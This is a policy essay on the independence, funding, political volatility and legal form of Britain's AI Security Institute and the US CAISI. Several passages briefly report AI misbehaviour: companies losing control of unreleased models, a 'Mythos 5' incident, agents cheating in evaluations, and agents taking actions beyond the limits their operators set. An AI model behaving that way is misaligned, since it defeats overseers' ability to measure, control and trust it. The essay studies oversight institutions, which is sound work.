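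The letter also warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. To judge how close, AISI would need to know how much of a company's research its models already do, how often people check that work, and how often the checks find mistakes. No level of access to a finished model would reveal those facts. They are in the company's internal records, which a testing agreement need not cover.

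## Freedom from commercial pressure

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such records private, and the same reasons affect what their safety researchers study and publish. Advocates of a public laboratory expect its staff to be free of those constraints. Public employment removes some of them, but commercial interests can also influence an institute through its models, funders, staff and ministers.

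### Four pressures

Researchers in a company can face commercial pressure in four ways. They may have to drop a long project to help ship the next product. Their managers have to raise money and so prefer work that investors or customers will value. Their findings may embarrass their employer, and they may have to keep good results secret from rivals.

A public institute sells nothing, so it has no product to release and no commercial rivals. AISI loses no customers if OpenAI reads its proof about debate, and the proof does more good if OpenAI uses it. AISI does have deadlines, though. Its testers work to the developers' release dates. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) also recommends four to six months for outside projects that AISI funds directly, which is too short to prove most new theorems, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project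 in general.

AISI still has to raise money, but from ministers instead of investors. It can criticise a company without embarrassing its own employer, but it needs that company's cooperation, and it works for a government that wants the AI industry to grow.

### Access as leverage

A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can stop sharing its models, and AISI has no legal means of objecting. There is no public evidence that any developer has withheld a model for this reason. OpenAI still let AISI test Astra in September, months after The New York Times had reported how quickly AISI's red team broke ChatGPT's safeguards. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1, but the White House's wish for American testing first explains that better than retaliation does. The timing could suggest retaliation, since AISI had reported the misbehaviour of Mythos 5 four weeks earlier, but Anthropic later published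 its own account of the same incident.

Self-censorship would be much harder to detect. An institute that wants access to next year's models may soften a criticism or leave it out. AISI already keeps some research private for security reasons, so outsiders would probably not notice the omission.

According to a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI's agreements with developers give it access to their models and waive the companies' terms of service so that it can try to break the safeguards. CAISI shares its results in confidence, partly to help the companies improve those safeguards. A company could obstruct this testing by withdrawing the waiver, even without cutting off access to the model.

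The main protection is that several companies take part, so the absence of one attracts attention. In a letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. They complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. An institute with a right to see the models would have less to lose by publishing what it found.

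### Company money and company credits

AI companies also support some public research, with money or in kind. OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic will supply to Britain's new laboratory for biological threats. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) describes a similar promise from the chipmaker Nvidia.

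| Company | Recipient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment Project | £5.6 million in cash |
| OpenAI | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to models |
| Anthropic | AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Nvidia | British academic laboratories | $250 million of computing over five years |

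OpenAI's cash made up about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, enough for roughly 12 average grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company did not influence the selection and that its money let the fund support more proposals that reviewers had already approved. The timetable fits this account, since full proposals were due by 15 October 2025 and OpenAI joined publicly only in February 2026, when AISI announced the winners.

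Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund from the start, and its rules also let them assess applications. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), stated that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", but did not specify how much weight those scores would carry. The panel that assessed full proposals was independent of the AISI researchers who had helped applicants write them, but this did not protect against influence from the funders.

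There is no public evidence that a company steered a grant, and the award to LawZero suggests that the backers did not insist on work that suited their products. LawZero is training part of its system to have as little agency as possible, so this part is meant to check claims without pursuing goals of its own. The backers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI agents.

Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind are two of the fund's seven expert advisers, according to the UK government. The AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, though under the application guidance, they had no part in choosing individual grants. Some overlap between advisers, companies and applicants is hard to avoid in such a small field. A published rule on when advisers must stand aside would help.

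The rules on publication are vaguer. AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and on who paid for it, and that they should check the funder's requirements before releasing results. For-profit applicants could receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and AISI warned that such projects might involve commercial information that needed protection. No dispute over a paper has become public. But researchers need to know in advance that a backer cannot delay a paper showing that its training method makes models dishonest, and a case-by-case rule does not assure them of that.

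The technology news site Digit.fyi complained instead that £27 million is negligible compared with the sums going into AI development. This imbalance also matters for the fund's independence, because the fund would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI stopped giving, while OpenAI would barely notice the difference.

Credits tie a laboratory to its donors more closely than cash does, because a credit from Anthropic buys only Anthropic's models. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that company contributions could make up two thirds of the Biosecurity Lab's £300 million, and that none of that share is cash. The lab will begin by detecting biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments. The companies would naturally like both efforts to succeed, though nothing suggests that they chose these tasks.

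A more serious conflict would arise if the lab studied whether its donors' models make it easier to create a pathogen. It may well have to, because its remit includes biological risks that AI creates. The government plans to set up the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. At the launch in October 2026, the government had not yet described the committee's powers or named a director. The most useful safeguard would be enough unrestricted public money for the lab to buy a model from its donors' competitors whenever it needed one.

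The computing Nvidia donates is worth $50 million a year, more than half of AISI's annual budget. It is for research on the safety of AI agents, so in this case the donor chose the field. That is a good subject, but Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on and will sell more if customers trust agents with more work. Alignment theory needs few chips, so it gains little from a gift of this kind.

### Staff who move between institutes and companies

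The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It needs them because few other people know how frontier models work. But someone who has left a company may still own its shares, and someone who hopes to join one may not want to offend it. Shares are easier to deal with, since an employer can require staff to declare or sell them, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic, but nobody has to declare where they hope to work next. Short contracts make this worse, because a tester whose post is about to end may be applying to the same companies whose models they are grading.

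General rules for public employees offer some protection. American law bars federal employees from official work on matters in which they have a financial interest. British civil servants need approval for some jobs they take soon after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period.

No public evidence shows that either institute softened a finding to please a past or future employer of its staff. In the best-known departures from AISI's alignment team, the staff left for a nonprofit they had founded, not a company. Conflicts of interest matter much more when staff judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, often using tests that outsiders cannot repeat, than when they write a proof about debate, which any competent mathematician can check.

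### Governments that want to sell AI

The clearest evidence of commercial interest affecting an institute's work comes from the US government rather than a company. NIST's March presentation lists five areas of focus for CAISI, including spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. NIST also makes CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government, and expects it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties give CAISI a reason to publicise faults in Chinese models and say less about faults in American ones.

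CAISI's published work leans toward assessments of Chinese models. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for research into whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, with results published where appropriate. American developers receive the results for their own models in confidence. In late November 2026, CAISI's official page featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

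This is evidence about CAISI's choice of subjects, not evidence that any result is wrong. CAISI needs no company's permission to test an open-weight model, and Chinese models may in fact be easier to hijack, as CAISI's automated attacks indicated. CAISI has also published research unflattering to the technology, on how AI agents cheat in evaluations.

Britain has a milder version of the same conflict. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it. A minister who funds alignment for that reason will welcome evidence that a method works. Evidence that no known method will work is at least as valuable, but much less likely to encourage adoption.

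AISI has nevertheless given ministers bad news. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister expressing doubts about current safety techniques, although the government had followed a more lenient AI policy than the rest of Europe, according to Fischer-Nielsen (2026) in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*. Downing Street published the letter the day after it was dated, and AISI put it on its own website. The letter is good evidence that AISI's directors will be frank with ministers, but weaker evidence that they can be equally frank with the public, because the prime minister had asked them to publish it.

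Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose giving AISI a commercial role. It would support Britain's AI assurance industry, made up of firms that test AI systems for customers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help firms build on its Inspect software and help set the requirements for government contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit. The plan might improve testing across the economy, but it would give AISI a stake in the success of firms whose standards it had helped to set.

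### The case for a laboratory inside an AI company

If public institutes depend so heavily on companies, putting the laboratory inside one may be simpler. *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay by the pseudonymous distressedscientists, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most plausible hosts for a broad research laboratory on the scale of Bell Labs, because they have the computers, capital and talent. The essay estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $70–100 million. Such a run uses about 50 times as much computing as the largest research award on Isambard-AI provides.

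The argument is even stronger for alignment. Besides having the models, training records and engineers in one place, a company usually encounters new problems first, and it can use what it discovers. A researcher at Google DeepMind who finds a better way to train honest models can take it to the colleagues who train the next model, while a researcher at AISI has to persuade a company to try it. On the Bell Labs checklist, an AI company does better than AISI on almost everything except insulation from competitors.

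Tsao, who proposes corporate laboratories for science in general, blames their disappearance on companies making profit their main goal, which he considers incompatible with basic research. AT&T could wait for a longer-lasting laser because no rival network was about to take its customers. AI companies are racing each other, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. A safety team that finds a serious flaw in a training method may be asking its employer to delay a release while a competitor goes ahead, so a team that is better at finding problems can cost the company more.

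Advocates of company laboratories know this and suggest protections. *The Next Bell Labs* proposes reserving 15% of the computing time in a designated budget for exploratory work and publishing results by default. But a panel would first check for dangerous or commercially sensitive findings, and a technique that makes a model more reliable could easily count as commercially sensitive. The essay also concedes that investors may regard open-ended science as a waste of money.

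Under Tsao's proposal, each laboratory would receive about $100 million a year from government or charities and $20 million from its corporate host. After perhaps ten years, reviewers would judge the laboratory on its contribution to public science, ignoring any commercial benefit to the host. This would largely remove the need to please investors. However, the host would still own the models and decide when to release them. The public share of funding for a single laboratory would also exceed AISI's entire budget.

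OpenAI, one of the obvious hosts, says companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. It particularly wants outsiders to do conceptual and theoretical work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI has an interest in looking open to outside research, but the division of labour it describes is sensible.

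### Institutes compared with company safety teams

Company safety teams do discuss their employers' problems publicly. Anthropic published an account of the Mythos 5 incident and raised its estimate of catastrophic risk, and Google DeepMind's researchers have published much of the best work on debate, including its failures. An institute's advantage is therefore one of degree, and its size depends on the research.

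Public institutes have a clear advantage in choosing long-term questions. No product team can claim their researchers' time, and nobody's revenue depends on the answers. This freedom could offset the narrowness that Irving saw in company safety teams. Institutes should also find it easier to share a method that would help every developer, since they have no reason to withhold it from any.

Freedom from commercial pressure is a much smaller advantage when institutes test unreleased models. An institute has no financial stake in the product, but the company developing it controls access, and the US government, which runs CAISI, also wants the product to sell. AISI is better insulated from this pressure than CAISI because Britain has less at stake in the success of American developers, although that also leaves it with less influence over them.

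AISI has the most independence in alignment theory, which is also the field in which it lost several of its most experienced people.

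## Changes of government, name and mission

AISI can pursue alignment theory only as long as ministers allow it. Since November 2023 it has worked under three prime ministers, and CAISI has worked under two presidents. Both institutes have changed their names and now answer to different officials. Some of these changes barely affect researchers, but others could end a long project within weeks.

### What politicians can change

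For an institute, political volatility is the risk that politicians will abolish it or change its budget, parent department, leaders, topics, or permission to publish.

A long research project depends on the institute's choice of topics almost as much as on its existence. Ministers would end AISI's alignment programme if they told it to drop alignment, even if they doubled its budget. A new department or director may delay work by only a few months, unless the new managers also want different research. Under a publishing ban, researchers can continue their work, but outsiders cannot check or use the results, as happened with public-key cryptography at GCHQ.

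Long projects also run these risks for longer. If a political decision has a 20% chance of ending a project each year, a four-month evaluation has a 93% chance of finishing and a five-year project has a 33% chance. If the yearly risk is 5%, the chances are 98% and 77%. Nobody has measured the real risk, but a testing team can clearly tolerate much more upheaval than a team of theorists.

### Britain: three prime ministers and two departments

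Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI as a taskforce in the spring of 2023, renamed it once, and then made it the AI Safety Institute that November. Eight months later Labour won a general election. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, kept the institute and its research, even though his government shelved £1.3 billion that Sunak's had promised for public computing, including money for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

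In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also added a criminal misuse team, which AISI would run with the Home Office.

The alignment programme grew after the name change. AISI included alignment in the research agenda it published three months later, and the Alignment Project opened that July. Alignment researchers had reason to worry about the new name, because "security" suggests defence against an attacker and a misaligned model can do harm without one. But the name may have helped, since a minister can defend spending on national security more easily than spending on the theory of honest debate. Still, Kyle needed only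 an announcement, not a vote in Parliament, to narrow the institute's remit, and a later minister could remove alignment in the same way.

Soon after becoming prime minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023 and which had housed AISI from the start. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Science went to an enlarged business department and digital government to the culture department. A new AI Taskforce, with its own prime ministerial adviser, would direct the government's strategy and look for ways to use AI to increase growth and improve public services.

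On 30 November, AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to the prime minister on its website. The page's footer still listed AISI under the department that Burnham had abolished four months earlier. This is a minor detail, and if anything it suggests that the move did little to disrupt people's daily work.

Dunlop argues against the reorganisation in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works. Dunlop writes that the department had a clear purpose and had only just recovered from the trouble of setting itself up. Moving responsibilities requires new computer systems and common pay scales, takes up working time, and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. It also creates uncertainty for research institutions that relied on the department's attention and money. Dunlop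 argues that if Burnham thought the department was weak, he should have given it more backing.

Part of that criticism applies to AISI. The business secretary is now responsible for research funding, as Verdict notes, while AISI is part of the Cabinet Office. British research agencies contributed to the Alignment Project when they and AISI had the same parent department, and a new round would need two departments to agree. AISI had expected to open its second round of grants in the summer of 2026, when Burnham broke up the department. No public evidence shows that the reorganisation stopped the round, but it is as plausible a cause as the departure of the researchers who ran the first one.

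The argument for the move is that people near the prime minister get things done. Since July, AISI has won more money, its minister has helped to recover its access to American models, and the prime minister has quoted its advice to Parliament. But governments everywhere became more worried about AI in those months, so AISI might have gained as much if it had stayed in its old department. It had a link to Downing Street even before the move, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer reported.

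Dunlop doubts that a central position gives a unit much power, pointing out that the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office. The position may not be permanent either. In the same reorganisation, Burnham moved several units out of the Cabinet Office to slim it down, including those dealing with equality, fraud and the security of foreign investments. A later prime minister could decide that an institute with more than 100 technical staff doesn't belong there.

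### The United States: three names and a stop on publishing

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, two days before his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it with powers that NIST already had, and because its own testing relied on voluntary agreements. But the government gave up a legal right to information about models in training, and testing finished models can't replace that information.

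The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In early March NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees, who are new to their posts and can be removed with few formalities. Staff had feared far worse because press reports in February had put the likely number at about 500. It is unclear how many of the 70 worked on AI safety, but the institute had done most of its hiring in the previous year, so most of its staff were vulnerable to a cut aimed at the newest employees. An old laboratory such as NIST's physics division would lose some promising young scientists in the same cut but keep nearly all its senior ones.

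That month NIST also rewrote its agreement with outside research partners. It removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked partners to help reduce "ideological bias" in models.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, which sounded like a break with the past. But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the campaign group ARI welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. ARI was largely right about testing, which continued and later expanded. The change was more serious for alignment, because NIST tells the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, whereas theorists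 who work on debate are preparing for a failure that nobody can yet demonstrate, in models that don't yet exist.

The second renaming, in autumn 2026, mattered much less. On 29 September Trump issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with AI companies (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The order directed the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, and its list of tasks stayed nearly the same apart from the new term.

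The centre's leaders changed more often than its name. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026 partly because the administration disliked his former employer, Anthropic. When Chris Fall resigned in July, Arvind Raman replaced him only as acting director because he also had NIST to run (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). A director in that position can keep a centre going, but would find it hard to commit it to a programme lasting until 2031.

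### The order of June 2026 and Senator Budd's objection

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the government's testing of AI to security agencies. Under the order, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the press reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

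There is a sensible argument for keeping some of these results secret, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into hospital computer systems would help attackers. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model deceives its users, and weaker still for a theorem.

Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter released on 30 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His main argument was that open findings help every researcher and company that builds on them. He added that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models. This second point is about competing with China, and it would be a stronger case for publishing a report on DeepSeek than a paper on why models cheat. But Budd belongs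 to the president's party, so support for open research at CAISI is not confined to the administration's opponents.

Budd addressed the letter to two White House officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, and sent Lutnick a copy. Cairncross and Kratsios were probably the right recipients, because Lutnick had invited them around April to help manage CAISI, according to a report that Reuters summarised in October.

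By early December CAISI had partly resumed publishing, if it ever stopped completely. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction. The 21-page public report concludes that the Chinese model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released the previous December. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued guidance for companies, and in November CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using AI. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

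Yet on 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Both accounts can be true if the administration allows the centre to publish guidance and reports on Chinese models but not reports on American ones. In late 2024, the institute and AISI jointly published their tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but CAISI does not appear to have resumed that practice.

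The secrecy extends beyond CAISI. The White House cyber office refused to hand over key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What the president's task force left to CAISI

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* that the task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

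CAISI still tests models and writes guidance, but senior politicians and security officials decide what to do about the results. This was already true before the task force existed. In June, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model days before the government restricted its export, and Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. The September accord could have given the centre a clearer job, because somebody has to check whether companies keep their promises, but the administration has not said who will.

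On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

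Supporters of AISI's move make the same argument, and being close to power helps an institute that can speak publicly for itself. The two cases differ mainly in what happened to the institutes. AISI moved as a whole, under its own directors, and kept publishing. CAISI may lose three senior people from a much smaller staff, has no permanent director, and cannot publish freely.

Events can also push a government back towards a subject it has dropped. The October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), covers cases in which AI agents break the limits set for them by taking significant actions that neither their operator nor an attacker told them to take. This comes close to describing misalignment, a word missing from the list of tasks CAISI received sixteen months earlier. The guidance's ten practices, which include monitoring agents, shutting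 down unwanted activity and notifying the government, would help a company contain such an incident. Finding out why the agent acted that way would take research that is still not among CAISI's tasks.

### A five-year project at each institute

Suppose that in November 2023 each institute gave three theorists five years to find rules for debate that defeat obfuscated arguments. They would need salaries, colleagues and permission to publish, but no frontier model. The British team would have gone through the following political changes by December 2026.

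| Date | Change | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour replaces the Conservatives | None |
| August 2024 | Ministers shelve money for public supercomputers | None on the theorems, some on later experiments |
| February 2025 | "Safety" becomes "Security" | A few days spent explaining how debate serves security |
| July 2026 | Burnham takes office, abolishes DSIT and moves AISI | Some weeks of administration, and harder joint funding |
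| September 2026 | The White House asks companies to withhold new models | None |
| October 2026 | The government promises AISI more money | Possibly an extra colleague |
| November 2026 | The prime minister gives AISI standards to draft | Possibly months of lost time for senior staff |

The American team would have had a harder time.

| Date | Change | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | None at once, but the policy behind the project has gone |
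| February 2025 | The first director leaves | The team loses a sponsor |
| March 2025 | NIST dismisses probationary staff | Could end the project if the theorists are recent recruits |
| March 2025 | NIST removes "AI safety" from its agreement with partners | Outside collaborators have a reason to change subject |
| June 2025 | New name and new tasks | The project no longer fits the centre's tasks |
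| October–November 2025 | The government shuts down for 43 days | Up to six weeks lost |
| April 2026 | The White House removes a director after four days and begins to co-manage CAISI | New managers to persuade |
| June 2026 | Security agencies take over much of the testing, and CAISI's reports stop | Probably none on a theorem, though a cautious manager might delay it |
| July 2026 | Another director resigns | New managers to persuade again |
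| September–October 2026 | Third name, new task force, senior officials due to leave | Fewer people who know why the project exists |

The British project would probably still be running. Its worst setback would have been losing Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues in 2026, which no politician ordered. The American project would probably have ended in June 2025, or turned into something closer to CAISI's tasks, such as a study of models that cheat in evaluations. One sympathetic senior scientist would not have saved it. Paul Christiano, who helped to start this line of research, was CAISI's head of AI safety as recently as July 2026, and alignment theory is still not one of its tasks.

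A real project shows that upheaval alone need not end research. In February 2025 the US institute agreed to do joint research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The agreement stayed in place through both renamings and the departures of two directors. In October 2026 it produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and chemical weapons were on CAISI's list of tasks throughout. The project also took 20 months, a third of the time the theorists would need.

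The theorists might have done better elsewhere in NIST. In 2026 NIST announced a proof that extends the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems showed that some mathematical truths cannot be proved within a given system. The agency could therefore still publish fundamental theory about AI, at least outside the centre that tests frontier models and attracts the White House's attention.

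Britain's record is better, but all three prime ministers since 2023 have wanted AISI to succeed, so nobody knows how it would fare under one who did not. CAISI's difficulties began when a new president with different views took office. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, when a five-year project that starts now would still have more than two years to run.

### When ministers pay attention

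AISI now has almost the opposite problem, because ministers want a great deal from it. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The next day he asked them to publish the letter and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. The directors warned that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise it, but stressed how unsure they were, The Straits Times reported.

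Burnham responded by setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promising to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It will rest on four principles: people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check them, and the public benefits. AISI must publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That meeting comes before Britain takes over the presidency, so AISI has weeks to do it. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the AI companies.

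These are reasonable requests from a government that has just received such a letter. They are also urgent, visible and tied to summits, so a manager will find it hard to put work on a theorem ahead of them. Alignment researchers best understand how humans might lose control of AI, which makes them the obvious people to draft a standard on keeping it. At Bell Labs, Mervin Kelly responded to such pressure by giving basic research its own unit. AISI could similarly excuse a few theorists from briefing and drafting, although it would be asking them to stay out of the most important policy discussions in their field.

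Attention may also help fundamental research. The principle of human control includes being able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and to step in. Turning this principle into a standard requires a test that a company can pass or fail. Given the doubts that AISI's directors expressed about current safety techniques, an honest draft would have to list several things that nobody knows how to measure. Ministers committed to the standard would then have a stronger reason to fund the research needed to measure them than they had when only a few researchers were interested in alignment.

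That would work only if they stayed interested. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a major issue since he took office in July. Interest that grew so much in four months could fade just as quickly, whereas the obfuscated arguments problem took researchers about five years.

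## Legal and organisational forms that could repair the weaknesses

Premise 5 holds if some arrangement can overcome the known weaknesses of public bodies: civil-service hiring, political change and limited access to frontier models. The first two depend largely on an institute's legal form. A law can make researchers less dependent on ministers' interest in AI, even though it cannot make that interest last. Access depends much less on legal form, because a company can refuse to share a model just as easily whatever form the institute takes.

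### An institute inside a ministry

AISI's staff are civil servants in the Cabinet Office, and ministers decide what the institute works on. It can expect funding until March 2029. Ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament and could close it the same way, as Burnham abolished the department it used to belong to. Companies share models with it voluntarily, though its minister can lobby on its behalf, as he did in October.

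The main advantage of this form is speed. Sunak's government created the institute within months, whereas most of the alternatives need legislation, a competition or a treaty. Developers may release several generations of models before those alternatives open.

### Writing CAISI into law

CAISI also sits inside a ministry, and several bills would write it into law. Section 101 of the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu, would establish the centre for six years under the director of NIST or someone the director chose. The centre would have to support research on risks "across several timescales". This is broader than CAISI's present instruction to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and could include a team working on debate. The centre would also have to follow rules on scientific integrity and let staff report violations in confidence, which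 might help a researcher whose findings a political appointee wanted to soften.

However, the bill would authorise only $10 million, for one year, and it makes the whole centre subject to the availability of funds.

The House Science Committee (2026) considered a text that would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish the centre within NIST as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". This is apparently the bill that would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. According to Transformer, the bill also calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do much the same work as it does now, a little better.

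A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would immediately move the centre out of NIST, authorise $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of a system of private auditors, as LawAI explains. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the secretary can also dismiss the director, they could change the leadership as often as the White House did in 2026.

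Hiring needs separate repairs. IFP notes that NIST can already use special pay scales to pay senior scientists above the normal federal ceiling. It also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could fund fellowships with money from companies and charities. The fellowships would help with recruitment, but company donations would create the same conflicts of interest as company donations to the Alignment Project.

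### ARIA's legal freedoms

Britain has already given one research body much stronger protection. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 made ARIA a corporation separate from the government. ARIA employs its own staff, who are not civil servants, and can pay them more than usual public salaries. It is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from the procurement rules that bind most public bodies. The Act also lets it back projects that will probably fail, provided the possible benefits are large enough.

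ARIA chooses its own programmes. Ministers appoint its chair and most of the other non-executive members of its board, but can remove them only on limited grounds, such as unfitness for the post or national security. Ministers cannot use their power to dissolve the agency until February 2032, ten years after its founding Act passed. An AISI given the same protection in 2027 would be safe from that power until 2037, which is long enough for two consecutive five-year projects.

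This protection has two gaps. Ministers still decide how large a grant ARIA receives, so they could severely underfund the agency without closing it. They can also give it directions in the interests of national security. That exception would rarely affect research on subjects such as new materials, but the government already treats AI safety as a matter of national security. A similar Act for AISI would need to define the exception narrowly, or a minister could use it to redirect the whole institute.

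In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but two years later it had done neither.

The government could protect a small group of theorists sooner by placing them at ARIA, which is allowed to conduct research as well as fund it. The group would need little access to unreleased models, so it would lose little by being further from the prime minister. But ARIA would have to adapt, because it mostly works through programme directors who serve for a few years and fund outside teams, and it has no tradition of employing scientists for a whole career.

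### A contractor-operated laboratory

An AI safety laboratory run like Sandia, with an outside organisation as the employer, could offer permanent jobs above the federal pay ceiling and keep running if its operator were replaced. But Congress would still set its budget each year, and the sponsoring department would still set its programme and could close it.

NIST already has a small version, a cybersecurity research centre that the non-profit MITRE has run for it since 2014. Federal rules give the operator more access to sensitive government data and suppliers' trade secrets than an ordinary contractor gets. In return, the operator must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms. A company might trust such a centre with an unreleased model, but the rules would not oblige the company to hand one over.

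The government would have to choose the operator carefully. OpenAI could not credibly run a laboratory that examined Anthropic's models, so a university or a non-profit would be a better choice.

Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has secure facilities, an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, and long experience working with contractors. The move alone would not make CAISI contractor-operated, and its staff might work mostly on weapons and energy.

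British experience is less encouraging. Serco, a services company, ran the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, from 1995 until the end of 2014. The government then took the laboratory back into public ownership and brought in two universities as partners, evidently because it thought a measurement laboratory needed closer ties to academic science than Serco had given it.

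### Independent laboratories on block grants

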